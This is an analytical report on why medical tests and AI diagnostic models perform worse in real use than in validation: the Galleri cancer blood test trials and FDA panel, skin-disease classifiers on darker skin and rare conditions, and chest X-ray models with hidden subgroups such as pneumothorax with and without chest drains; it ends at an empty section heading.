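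The English trial, NHS-Galleri, enrolled people aged 50 to 77 and randomly assigned half of them to take the test once a year for three years. The other half also gave blood, which the researchers stored without testing. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate the test was in each round.

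All three studies also report sensitivity separately for 12 types of cancer that the researchers chose in advance because together they cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. These are cancers of the anus, bladder, bowel, oesophagus, head and neck, liver and bile duct, lung, ovary, pancreas and stomach, plus lymphoma and myeloma.

| Study | People or tests | Sensitivity, all cancers | Sensitivity, 12 deadly types | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
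|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCGA | 4,077 | 51.5% | 76.3% | 99.5% | not meaningful |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 32,007 | 39.3% | 69.8% | 99.64% | 60.3% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 1 | 70,325 | 37.2% | 63.4% | 99.56% | 58.0% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 2 | 64,498 | 27.1% | 47.6% | 99.60% | 50.4% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 3 | 62,323 | 26.7% | 50.7% | 99.50% | 45.8% |
| NHS-Galleri, all rounds | 197,146 | 30.7% | 54.7% | 99.55% | 52.0% |

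The 54.7% figure comes from Quartr's *GRAIL (GRAL) Study result summary*, an investors' digest, and is consistent with the results for the separate rounds. The sensitivities in early results from PATHFINDER 2 were 40.4% and 73.7%, slightly above the final ones. CCGA can't provide a useful positive predictive value because 69% of its participants had cancer by design.

Galleri kept its specificity on realistic patients but lost sensitivity, the reverse of what happened to the ECG model trained on clear-cut cases in the Mayo Clinic experiment. The patients Tseng and colleagues added in that experiment all counted as healthy, so the model's errors on them could only be false alarms. Galleri's hard cases are people who do have cancer, with tumours that are small, slow-growing, or found by doctors months after the blood sample.

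The steady specificity is an average across ages. In NHS-Galleri, the false alarm rate was 0.18% among people in their fifties and 0.76% among those in their seventies, so a programme aimed at older people would raise more false alarms than expected from the table. It would also find more cancers, and in the trial the positive predictive value was similar across age groups.

### How much stage explains

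Doctors classify most cancers from stage I, small and confined to one place, to stage IV, spread to distant organs. Klein and colleagues found that the test detected 16.8% of stage I cancers, 40.4% of stage II, 77.0% of stage III and 90.1% of stage IV. The review *Early detection of multiple cancers* attributes the low figure for stage I to the small amount of DNA that early tumours release. Because detection varies so much by stage, the test's overall detection rate could be much lower in a screening population where many of the cancers are early.

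The published counts do not support this as the main explanation. In NHS-Galleri, 58% of the cancers were at stage I or II at diagnosis, compared with 55% in CCGA. Each sensitivity in the next table is the number of cancers detected divided by the total number in that group. "All other cancers" means those at stage III or IV and the few with no recorded stage.

| | Share at stage I–II | Sensitivity, stage I–II | Sensitivity, all other cancers | Sensitivity, all cancers |
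|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCGA | 55.0% | 27.5% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
| NHS-Galleri, all rounds | 58.3% | 20.6% | 44.9% | 30.7% |

If the test had kept its CCGA sensitivity within each group, its sensitivity in the trial would have been

(0.583 × 27.5%) + (0.417 × 80.7%) = 49.7%.

The different mix of stages therefore accounts for about 2 of the 21 points. Neal and colleagues combine stages I and II, so the trial could have had more stage I cancers in that group. But even if all the stage I and II cancers had been stage I, the same calculation gives 43%, a fall of 8 points. Using the stages in the trial's control group, which the test could not have affected, gives an estimate of about 49%.

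Doctors recorded these stages at diagnosis, up to a year after the blood sample, whereas patients in CCGA already had a diagnosis when they joined. A cancer found at stage III in the English trial may have been at stage I when the nurse drew the blood, so early disease may after all be the reason for much of the drop from 81% to 45% among the later-stage cancers, and probably is. Nobody can know what stage a cancer found later had reached on the day of the test, so Neal and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity by stage.

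### How much the type of cancer explains

Galleri's sensitivity differs even more between types of cancer than between stages. Over the three rounds in England, it detected 89% of liver and bile duct cancers and 2.5% of melanomas. Prostate and breast cancers made up 38% of all the cancers in the trial, and the test found roughly 13% of the prostate cancers and 16% of the breast cancers. Nabavizadeh and colleagues show that leaving out both types raises sensitivity in PATHFINDER 2 from 39.3% to 54.9%.

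The 12 deadly types made up roughly half of the cancers in CCGA and 39% of those in NHS-Galleri. Reweighting the CCGA figures to the trial's shares, as above, lowers overall sensitivity by about five points. This effect overlaps with that of stage, because doctors find many breast and prostate cancers early, so by these estimates the two together account for at most seven points. The mix of types can't explain the whole drop, since sensitivity for the 12 deadly types alone fell by 22 points, as much as for all cancers.

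Other screening also increases the number of cancers the blood test is known to have missed. Of the 440 people in PATHFINDER 2 who received a cancer diagnosis within the year, 91 had tested negative on Galleri and learned of their cancer from a mammogram, a prostate test or another screening method. These cases lower Galleri's measured sensitivity, which would have been higher in a country with no breast or prostate screening because fewer of the cancers the test missed would have been diagnosed within the year.

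Nabavizadeh and colleagues argue that current care was adequate for most of these misses, because they were stage I cancers or types for which a recommended screening test exists. This is reasonable for a slow-growing prostate cancer, which may never harm the patient. The argument is weaker for stage I cancers of types that have no other screening test. These made up more than half of the misses among those types, and a test for early detection ought to find them.

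### What changes after the first round

When people take a screening test for the first time, their undiagnosed cancers have built up over years and include large ones that are easy to detect. A year later, most of those are gone. The cancers left to detect are those that have appeared since and those that the test missed before and may well miss again. Screening researchers call the first round "prevalent" and later rounds "incident".

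Sensitivity in England fell from 37.2% in the first round to about 27% in each of the next two. Stage explains almost none of this drop either, because the share of cancers at stage I or II rose only from 57% to 59%. Tumours at the same stage can release very different amounts of DNA, and the first round probably detected many of those that release a lot, leaving fewer for later rounds. This is also a change in case mix, but no one recorded how much DNA the tumours released.

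For a health service planning to test people every year, the later rounds are a better guide than the first. PATHFINDER 2 predicted the first English round well (39.3% against 37.2%), but it tested each person only once, so it could not have predicted the later rounds. The number of people tested to find one cancer rose from 168 in the first round to 247 in the second and 243 in the third.

### A different way of counting missed cancers

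Another part of the fall comes from a change in what "sensitivity" means. In CCGA, a miss was a known cancer that the test failed to detect. Researchers cannot count misses this way among people without symptoms, because doctors do not look for hidden tumours in everyone who tests negative. PATHFINDER 2 and NHS-Galleri therefore report episode sensitivity, which is the share of people diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of their blood sample who had tested positive.

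Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers in the year after a round of testing, and 25 of them had barely begun on the day of the test, so no blood test could have found them. A test that detects half of the other 75 will have an episode sensitivity of about 38%, although it found 50% of the cancers it could have found. The 25 is invented, and nobody knows the real number.

The definition can also raise the figure. A cancer the test misses is never counted if it causes no symptoms for more than a year. A positive result starts a search that may bring a diagnosis forward into the 12 months, where it counts as a success. In the first round of NHS-Galleri, doctors found 21% more cancers in the tested group than in the control group. An FDA panel discussed the problem in 2023, and the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2023) records the panel's view that it is critical to know who truly has cancer among those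 who test negative.

The 12-month limit also affects the positive predictive value. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 received a cancer diagnosis over the next two rounds, and in 44 of them the cancer was where the test had predicted. Counting those 44 as correct would raise the positive predictive value from 58% to 64%.

Nabavizadeh and colleagues warn against comparing episode sensitivity directly with sensitivity from a case-control study, and they are right that the two measure different things. The 21-point fall can still be roughly broken down. Sensitivity was about 14 points lower in the first English round than in CCGA, and the later rounds account for the other 6.5. Differences in the mix of cancer stages and types explain perhaps 7 of the 14 points. The rest comes from the 12-month definition and from differences between tumours that stage and type do not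 capture, but the data do not show how much each contributes.

### Which figure served decisions better

GRAIL launched Galleri in the United States in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, the same year Klein and colleagues published their results. The first customers and their doctors therefore had to rely mainly on figures from known patients. The next table applies CCGA's sensitivity and specificity to the English trial's population, in which 1.5% of people received a cancer diagnosis within a year of each test, and compares the predicted results with the actual ones.

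| Per 10,000 tests | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Risk of cancer after a positive result | Risk of cancer after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from CCGA | 80 | 75 | 49 | 62% | 0.8% |
| Observed in NHS-Galleri | 48 | 107 | 44 | 52% | 1.1% |

A doctor would respond to a positive test in much the same way in either case, because a 52% risk of cancer and a 62% risk both call for further tests. The case-control study was an adequate guide here because positive predictive value depends mostly on specificity when a disease is rare, and specificity did not fall much.

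The sensitivity measured in known patients was a poor guide to what a negative result means for people without symptoms. It implied that a negative result would halve the risk of a cancer diagnosis in the next year, from 1.5% to 0.8%, but in the trial the risk fell only to 1.1%. Someone who takes a negative result as proof of good health may ignore a symptom or skip a mammogram, and the lower sensitivity found in the trial is a better warning against this.

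CCGA was reasonably useful for deciding whether the test deserved a large trial. A case-control study needs far fewer people than a screening study, and this one showed that one blood sample could reveal dozens of types of cancer with few false alarms. But it may also have helped make the trial's planners too hopeful. They simulated how quickly cancers grow and when the test could detect them, and expected about 20% fewer late-stage diagnoses in the tested group. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, acknowledge that these assumptions led to projections of a larger and quicker change than they observed, and that later versions of the model have allowed for a lower sensitivity.

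### From finding cancers to helping patients

Even a perfectly realistic estimate of sensitivity does not show whether the test helps patients. A patient benefits only if the test finds the cancer earlier than doctors would have, and if treatment works better as a result. Net benefit, the measure that helped to choose between the ECG models, does not show this either, because it gives every detected case the same weight, whether or not detection changes what happens to the patient.

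NHS-Galleri had a control group, so it could examine part of the question. Its primary endpoint, the result the researchers had agreed in advance to judge it by, was the rate of stage III and IV cancers of the 12 deadly types. After three rounds and at least a year of further follow-up, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had been diagnosed with one. The rate in the tested group was 1.03 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. The trial missed its endpoint, and the interval rules out anything close to the 20% reduction the planners expected.

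The combined figure includes stages that changed in different directions. Sasieni and colleagues also counted each person once, by the highest stage recorded, which gives slightly different totals.

| Diagnoses after three rounds | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I–II, 12 deadly types | 647 | 559 |
| Stage III, 12 deadly types | 360 | 287 |
| Stage IV, 12 deadly types | 341 | 394 |
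| All stages, 12 deadly types | 1,421 | 1,298 |
| Diagnosed as an emergency, all types | 225 | 286 |

The rate of stage IV cancer was 14% lower in the tested group (ratio 0.86, interval 0.74 to 1.00), and the gap widened from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. Emergency diagnoses, typically made in hospital after a patient becomes very ill, were 21% less frequent. These patients tend to survive for less time than others with the same type and stage of cancer.

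When doctors catch a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV, the combined number of stage III and IV cancers stays the same, and this may have happened with some of these patients. The excess of late-stage cancers also came mainly from the first round. In the second and third rounds, the tested group had 5% and 12% fewer stage III and IV cancers than the control group, though both differences could be due to chance.

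In the table, the tested group had 20 more late-stage cancers of the 12 deadly types than the control group, but they made up a smaller share of all cancers of those types (49%, against 52%). The share fell only because doctors also found many more early cancers in the tested group, some of which might have stayed harmless. Sasieni and colleagues had chosen the rate of late-stage cancers rather than the share as their endpoint because the share can mislead in this way.

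### Three readings of the trial

Sasieni and colleagues conclude that the test did not significantly reduce late-stage cancer. They say it may reduce stage IV disease, though longer follow-up is needed to confirm this. They think the extra stage III cancers may be ones that would otherwise have appeared at stage IV, or ones whose counterparts in the control group have not yet been diagnosed. They cannot yet distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), but they doubt that overdiagnosis is common because tumours that release a lot of DNA tend to be aggressive. GRAIL sponsored the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with an academic trials unit, and some of the researchers work for the company.

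In its announcement after the FDA meeting, *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), GRAIL stresses that the test found four to seven times as many cancers as standard screening alone, mostly at earlier stages when a cure may still be possible. The first claim matches the trial, where all screening together found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. The second is true only if stage III counts as earlier, because 68% of the cancers that Galleri detected in England were at stages I to III and 39% were at stages I and II.

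Critics object to giving the secondary results so much weight. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings* that the company was treating a favourable trend as almost as persuasive as a statistically robust result. The objection is a strong one, because the researchers had planned to test further outcomes formally only if the primary one succeeded, and among many outcomes some will look good by chance. The stage IV result is more believable than most, because the trial's designers had named it in advance as the key secondary outcome and the difference grew with each round, as one would expect of a real effect. However, its confidence interval reaches 1.00, the value that indicates no effect.

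Another criticism concerns false alarms. When a mammogram is suspicious, doctors know which organ to examine. Clare Turnbull, a cancer geneticist at the same institute, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to conference abstract on the PATHFINDER II trial* that a positive result from a multi-cancer test is a big problem when doctors can find no cancer. In PATHFINDER 2, 46% of the people with false alarms had an invasive procedure during the first investigation, and people in whom doctors found no cancer waited a median of 70 days for the investigation to end. Such cases were rare (114 of 32,007 people).

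### The FDA panel

On 23 September 2026, the day after the trial results appeared in print, the FDA consulted a panel of outside experts on GRAIL's application to market Galleri for screening adults aged 50 and over. All ten voting members agreed that the test is safe. They voted 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The panel's discussion was more doubtful than its last vote suggests. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel objected to the words "early detection" because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective for that purpose. Panel member Victor van Berkel, who voted in favour, said that "my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one". The FDA's chief reviewer pointed out that the test missed two of every three cancers that doctors diagnosed over the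 following year, and warned of false reassurance. Based on the case-control figure, the test would have been expected to miss about one in two.

NHS-Galleri cannot show how common false reassurance would be, because its nurses contacted only people with positive results. The FDA reviewer is concerned about how customers behave after a negative result, and no one in the trial was given one.

The FDA's approval decision also won't depend on whether patients live longer. According to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026), the agency has said that it will not consider clinical benefit. GRAIL's application also has to connect the version of the test in these studies with the updated one now on sale. CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, reports that the application includes a comparison of the two.

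The FDA usually follows its panels but does not have to. It had announced no decision by early December 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in August that GRAIL's chief executive expected approval in the first part of 2027. Sasieni and colleagues plan to compare deaths from cancer in the two groups three and six years after the last visits in mid-2024. The trial was not large enough to guarantee a clear answer on deaths, and the FDA will probably decide before the first comparison is ready.

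## Skin-disease classifiers: rare diagnoses and darker skin

Developers of programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs often left whole groups of patients out of their tests. According to *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022), no earlier public test set had photographs of biopsy-proven skin cancer on dark skin. The collection that many developers relied on also lacked inflammatory and uncommon diseases. The team, mostly at Stanford University, built a set that included all of these and ran three existing models on it.

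### A matched set of biopsied lesions

The Stanford team searched ten years of records for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a lesion (an abnormal patch or growth) biopsied. In a biopsy, a doctor removes some or all of the lesion and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The clinic photographs every lesion before biopsy, usually with a smartphone held about six inches away, so each case had an ordinary photo as well as a reliable diagnosis. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to sunlight that doctors use as a rough guide to skin tone.

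The Diverse Dermatology Images set (DDI) has 656 photographs of 570 patients, and 26% of the photographs show cancers. Of the 656, 207 show dark skin (types V and VI), 208 show light skin (types I and II), and 241 show skin types in between, which were not matched. For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and their diagnoses had to be within three years of each other so that the phone cameras were similar. If there was no such lesion, the team used one with a related diagnosis and kept the ratio of cancers to benign lesions the same.

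The three models sort lesions into benign and malignant. ModelDerm is available online, and its developers trained it on white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is the Stanford team's rebuilt version of a well-known 2017 model. HAM 10000 is named after its training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs without seeing the patients, and the team combined their votes. The table gives the AUCs, and those labeled "common" exclude 92 photographs of diseases that affect fewer than about 1 in 10,000 people.

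| | Published | DDI, all | Light skin | Dark skin | Common, all | Common, light skin | Common, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

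The models' AUC fell by 0.25 to 0.32, and DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. HAM 10000 was the best of the three at ranking lesions but detected only 6% of the cancers, because the team had set its decision threshold on the model's original images and that threshold was far too high for the new ones.

### Skin tone, rarity and the rest of the fall

Matching gave the dark-skin and light-skin groups similar shares of cancers but not similar kinds. Uncommon cancers, such as those that had spread to the skin from another organ, made up 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin but only 7 of the 49 on light skin. A comparison of the two groups therefore mixes the effect of skin tone with the effect of rarity. The published sensitivities are precise enough to calculate how many cancers each model found in each group.

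| Cancers found | Light skin, common (42) | Light skin, uncommon (7) | Dark skin, common (16) | Dark skin, uncommon (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepDerm | 30 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Three dermatologists | 39 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. If the dark-skin cancers had included as few uncommon ones as the light-skin cancers, its sensitivity on them would have been

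(42/49 × 31%) + (7/49 × 19%) = about 29%.

Rarity thus accounts for about 7 points of the 46-point gap. The same calculation gives 10 of 28 points for ModelDerm and 18 of 44 for the dermatologists.

The remaining gap partly reflects thresholds. DeepDerm flagged 62% of the benign lesions on light skin and 32% of those on dark skin, so it was more likely to flag a lesion on light skin whether or not it was malignant. The dermatologists showed the same tendency. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and the AUC gap between light and dark skin disappears for ModelDerm and the dermatologists when the uncommon diseases are excluded. It persists for DeepDerm (0.64 on light skin against 0.55 on dark) and HAM 10000 (0.75 against 0.62), whose training images came mostly from white patients. These estimates are very uncertain because they include only 16 common cancers on dark skin, but skin tone plausibly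 has an effect apart from rarity. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pools many studies, reports an average AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

Darker skin and rare diagnoses don't explain most of the fall from the published scores. On light skin with common diseases, the three models still reached only 0.68, 0.64 and 0.75, which leaves between about two thirds and nine tenths of the drop. The old test sets probably explain part of it. The Stanford team had tested DeepDerm on a random fifth of the same pooled images that supplied its training data, the kind of split that Petrick and colleagues warn against. HAM 10000 had never trained on ordinary photographs. The biopsied lesions were also unusually hard to classify, which is the main objection to the evaluation.

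### Retraining on the diverse images

Daneshjou and colleagues then used DDI to improve the two models whose internal settings they could change. They fine-tuned each model by continuing its training on 60% of the photographs, used another 20% to choose the best version, and tested it on the last 20%. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| AUC | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
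|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning closed the gap by raising performance on dark skin without lowering it on light skin. Three training methods designed to even out performance across groups had failed to do this for DeepDerm when the team applied them to its old data, so the improvement seems to come from the new images. The harder test set led to a better tool, at least as measured on DDI.

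The size of the improvement is less certain. The test images came from the same clinics and cameras as the images used for fine-tuning, so the models may have learned features of Stanford's photographs as well as the look of disease on dark skin. A test on patients from a different hospital would separate the two. The team also published no results for the fine-tuned models on their older test sets. Training further on a few hundred new images can make a network worse at its earlier task, so a hospital that sees both kinds of patient would need to know whether DeepDerm still had an AUC of 0.88 on the images it was built for.

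Doctors may still be less accurate on dark skin when they use a model that performs equally well across skin tones. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* describes an experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Its designers followed the DDI result by fine-tuning their model on 31,219 images of varied skin. Without help, both groups of doctors were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The model's suggestions raised both groups' accuracy by more than 33%, but widened the gap between skin tones among the primary-care doctors.

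### Scoring a choice among hundreds of diagnoses

DDI tests only whether a model can tell if a lesion is cancer. Doctors usually want to know which disease a patient has, and some models choose among more than 400. With so many possible diagnoses, a model's score depends heavily on how the results are averaged.

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right, so every patient counts equally. To calculate balanced accuracy, testers find that share for each diagnosis and average the results, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. Top-3 accuracy counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis is among the model's first three suggestions, which suits a tool that offers a doctor several possible diagnoses.

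Suppose two models are evaluated on a test set with 500 cases of eczema, 400 of acne and 10 of each of ten rare diseases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema and acne, first suggestion right | 90% | 80% |
| Each rare disease, first suggestion right | 0% | 50% |
| Eczema and acne, right within three suggestions | 99% | 95% |
| Each rare disease, right within three suggestions | 20% | 70% |
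| **Accuracy over all cases** | 81% | 77% |
| **Top-3 accuracy over all cases** | 91% | 93% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 15% | 55% |

Model A's first guess is never correct for a rare disease, yet it has the higher plain accuracy, and the two models are almost level on top-3 accuracy. Only balanced accuracy, the average over diagnoses, shows the difference, because it gives each rare case 50 times the weight of a case of eczema. This weighting also means that one lucky guess on a rare disease moves the score by almost a full point, and no clinic sees twelve diseases equally often. Balanced accuracy shows how wide a range of diseases a model can diagnose, while plain accuracy on a representative test set estimates how many patients will get the right answer.

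Adding a new diagnosis to a test set can sharply lower a model's balanced accuracy, whereas adding more cases of a diagnosis already in the set doesn't change it if the model does equally well on them. A model that averages 82% over eight diagnoses drops to 73% if testers add a ninth that it never recognises. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a similar fall in a 2019 contest between skin-lesion classifiers. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on images like those in a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on a more varied set, where diagnoses missing from its training data were especially difficult.

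### Is the diverse set itself unrepresentative?

DDI includes only biopsied lesions, and doctors don't biopsy moles that are plainly harmless. The set therefore over-represents puzzling cases, and its scores can't be used to predict accuracy in a clinic. It also has too high a share of cancers, with fewer than three benign lesions for each malignant one. Han and Cho (2025), of the team behind ModelDerm, point out that most skin test sets have fewer than ten benign lesions for each malignant one and so do not reflect real prevalence.

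Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge the selection, but reply that an algorithm will be used on such ambiguous lesions in practice and that an easier set would not include them. How well this answers the objection depends on the intended use. A dermatologist who wants a second opinion on whether to biopsy sees much the same lesions as those in DDI, but someone who photographs every mole with a phone does not. DeepDerm correctly classified 53% of DDI's benign lesions. If only a tenth of the benign lesions that phone users photograph are as ambiguous as DDI's, and the model correctly classifies 95% of the others, its specificity for phone users would be about 91%. The 10% and 95% are invented, but they show how much specificity could change.

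The objection is much weaker for the cancers. Doctors normally confirm a skin cancer by biopsy even when it looks obvious, so the set includes obvious cancers too. Selection is therefore a less likely explanation for why DeepDerm missed 37 of the 48 cancers on dark skin. A university hospital probably sees more rare cancers than other clinics do, but DeepDerm also missed 11 of the 16 common ones. The comparison between skin tones is also sounder than the headline score, because patients in both groups had to have a biopsy to enter the set. It isn't perfect, because doctors may be slower to suspect cancer on dark skin and so biopsy different lesions.

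A test set that is diverse in one respect can still have gaps in another. DDI had no photographs from Asian patients, so in 2024 the researchers published a successor, DDI-2. Stanford University describes it as 665 photographs from 550 patients who identified themselves as Asian, covering 169 diagnoses. It is a convenience sample from one academic clinic, so it widens the range of patients but doesn't match any clinic's case mix.

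### The mix of conditions

Later studies have tried to better separate the effects of skin tone and disease. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on cases that 22 clinics around San Francisco, mostly primary-care practices, had sent to Stanford's dermatologists for advice. The model chooses among 419 conditions, and a panel of dermatologists supplied the reference diagnoses. Its top-3 accuracy was 82.6% on held-out cases like its training data, 73.6% on photographs taken by clinic staff, and 70.7% on photographs from patients.

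The Stanford cases included more infections, such as ringworm and shingles, and fewer cases of acne, eczema and moles. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the staff photographs to match the conditions in the training data, top-3 accuracy rose to 83.6%, eliminating the drop. When they instead reweighted the model's own held-out cases to match Stanford's mix, accuracy fell only to 78.9%, less than half the drop. The two results can differ because the model apparently did worse on the hard conditions in Stanford's cases than on those in its own held-out cases, so the same change in mix lowered accuracy more at Stanford. The difference in mix therefore accounted for somewhere between 4 points and the full 9.

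The model's errors had no significant association with age, sex or skin type. That is weak evidence about dark skin, because only 63 of the roughly 1,500 patients with a recorded skin type had type V or VI.

The same study offers the clearest evidence on how to retrain. It set aside a fifth of the Stanford cases for training and tested on the rest. Adding cases at random raised top-3 accuracy on staff photographs from 72.6% to 74.2%. Choosing them so that 70% had conditions scarce in the original training data raised it to 83.7%. Retraining only the model's last layer worked as well as retraining all of it. Without any new images, adjusting the model's outputs for the expected mix of conditions raised top-3 accuracy to 76.8%.

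In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) studied a much more extreme change of disease. They trained a network on two collections of skin-cancer images and tested it on photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the cancer images, over eight cancer-related diagnoses, and 0.21 on the photographs, over seven broad categories of skin disease, where guessing would give 0.14. A general-purpose network with no special training on skin scored lower on the cancer images (0.47) but higher on the photographs (0.31). The networks also differed in design, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that specialising in one group of diseases can lower performance on others, which the DDI experiment did not measure.

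Kunwor and colleagues also measured how four models' scores on DDI varied between skin-tone groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst group was sometimes the one with the lightest skin. They conclude that unfamiliar disease matters more than skin tone. This is convincing for a cancer model sent to a general clinic, but less convincing as a conclusion about skin tone. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and with three groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap between the best and worst. The effects of unfamiliar disease and skin tone were also measured on different tasks and scales.

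### Foundation models and language models

A foundation model learns from a very large, general collection of data before anyone adapts it to a task. PanDerm, trained on more than 2 million skin images, led on every task in a suite of 28 benchmarks, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. In a harder test in 2026, Anriot and colleagues gave 1,117 cases to PanDerm and 652 physicians. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the cases deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. PanDerm chose the right one of nine categories 72.2% of the time. Physicians averaged 65.9%, and those with more than ten years' experience reached 74.2%.

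PanDerm separated benign from malignant lesions much better than the physicians did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. PanDerm's specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%, which means it missed roughly three cancers in ten. Experienced dermatologists missed fewer. Comparing the net benefit of PanDerm and the dermatologists would show which suits a clinic better, as it did for the heart models.

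Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, on public test sets and on 5,811 real consultations from several hospitals. The models answered in free text, so a second language model judged whether the right diagnosis was among the first three. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had top-3 accuracies of 32% to 49% on three public sets and 25% on the hospital photographs. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the difference between the test sets is now more informative than the scores.

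Severe disease made up 44% of the hospital cases and about 19% of the public ones, but this difference cannot explain the fall in accuracy. For severity alone to produce GPT-4.1's drop of 24 points from the easiest public set, the model would have had to get almost every mild case right and almost every severe case wrong. MedGemma, the best of the freely downloadable models, was about equally accurate on mild and severe cases, yet its accuracy still fell from between 20% and 40% on the public sets to 13% on the hospital cases. Jiang and colleagues point to the varied lighting and framing of the photographs, and to the models' failure to pick out the features that distinguish one disease from another.

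Real consultations also include information that public test sets lack. GPT-4.1's top-3 accuracy rose from 25% to 39% when it received the referring doctor's notes along with the photographs. Accuracy was 47% when the notes named a suspected diagnosis and 32% when they did not, so some of the gain came from the doctor's guess. A wrong guess could also mislead the models.

Adding the patient's skin type to the prompt seems to help less. In 2026, researchers ran ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI photographs with the correct skin type, a wrong one or none in the prompt. The extra information did not make the diagnoses more accurate, according to the title of their *Supplementary Materials for “Fitzpatrick skin type prompting does not improve diagnostic accuracy” (2026)*.

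## Chest X-ray models: groups hidden inside one diagnosis

The Stanford team knew which patients the older skin test sets had left out. A test set can also contain an important group that nobody has labelled, so nobody can calculate the model's score on that group, however many images the set holds. The best-known example involves X-rays of collapsed lungs.

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. It can be fatal if untreated. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

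ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels cover 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but not chest drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the pneumothoraces with and without drains separately.

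| Pneumothorax images in the test set | Share | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

If a patient has a drain, a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so an alert adds nothing. A hospital would want the model for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and none of them has a drain. For those patients 0.77 is the better estimate, which a buyer could not have known from the 0.87 alone.

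The published figures aren't quite consistent. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the group AUCs in the special case where evaluators split only the sick people and compare each group with the same healthy people. That would give (0.80 × 0.94) + (0.20 × 0.77) = 0.91, not the published 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different comparison images for the two groups, but they don't explain the mismatch.

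Not every model has this weakness. The company harrison.ai reported in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* that its network had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and was not meaningfully worse in any subgroup tested. The researchers counted only differences of more than 0.05 as meaningful, which is lenient for such a strong model, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs of positive and negative cases that it ranks wrongly.

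### Three ways to look for hidden groups

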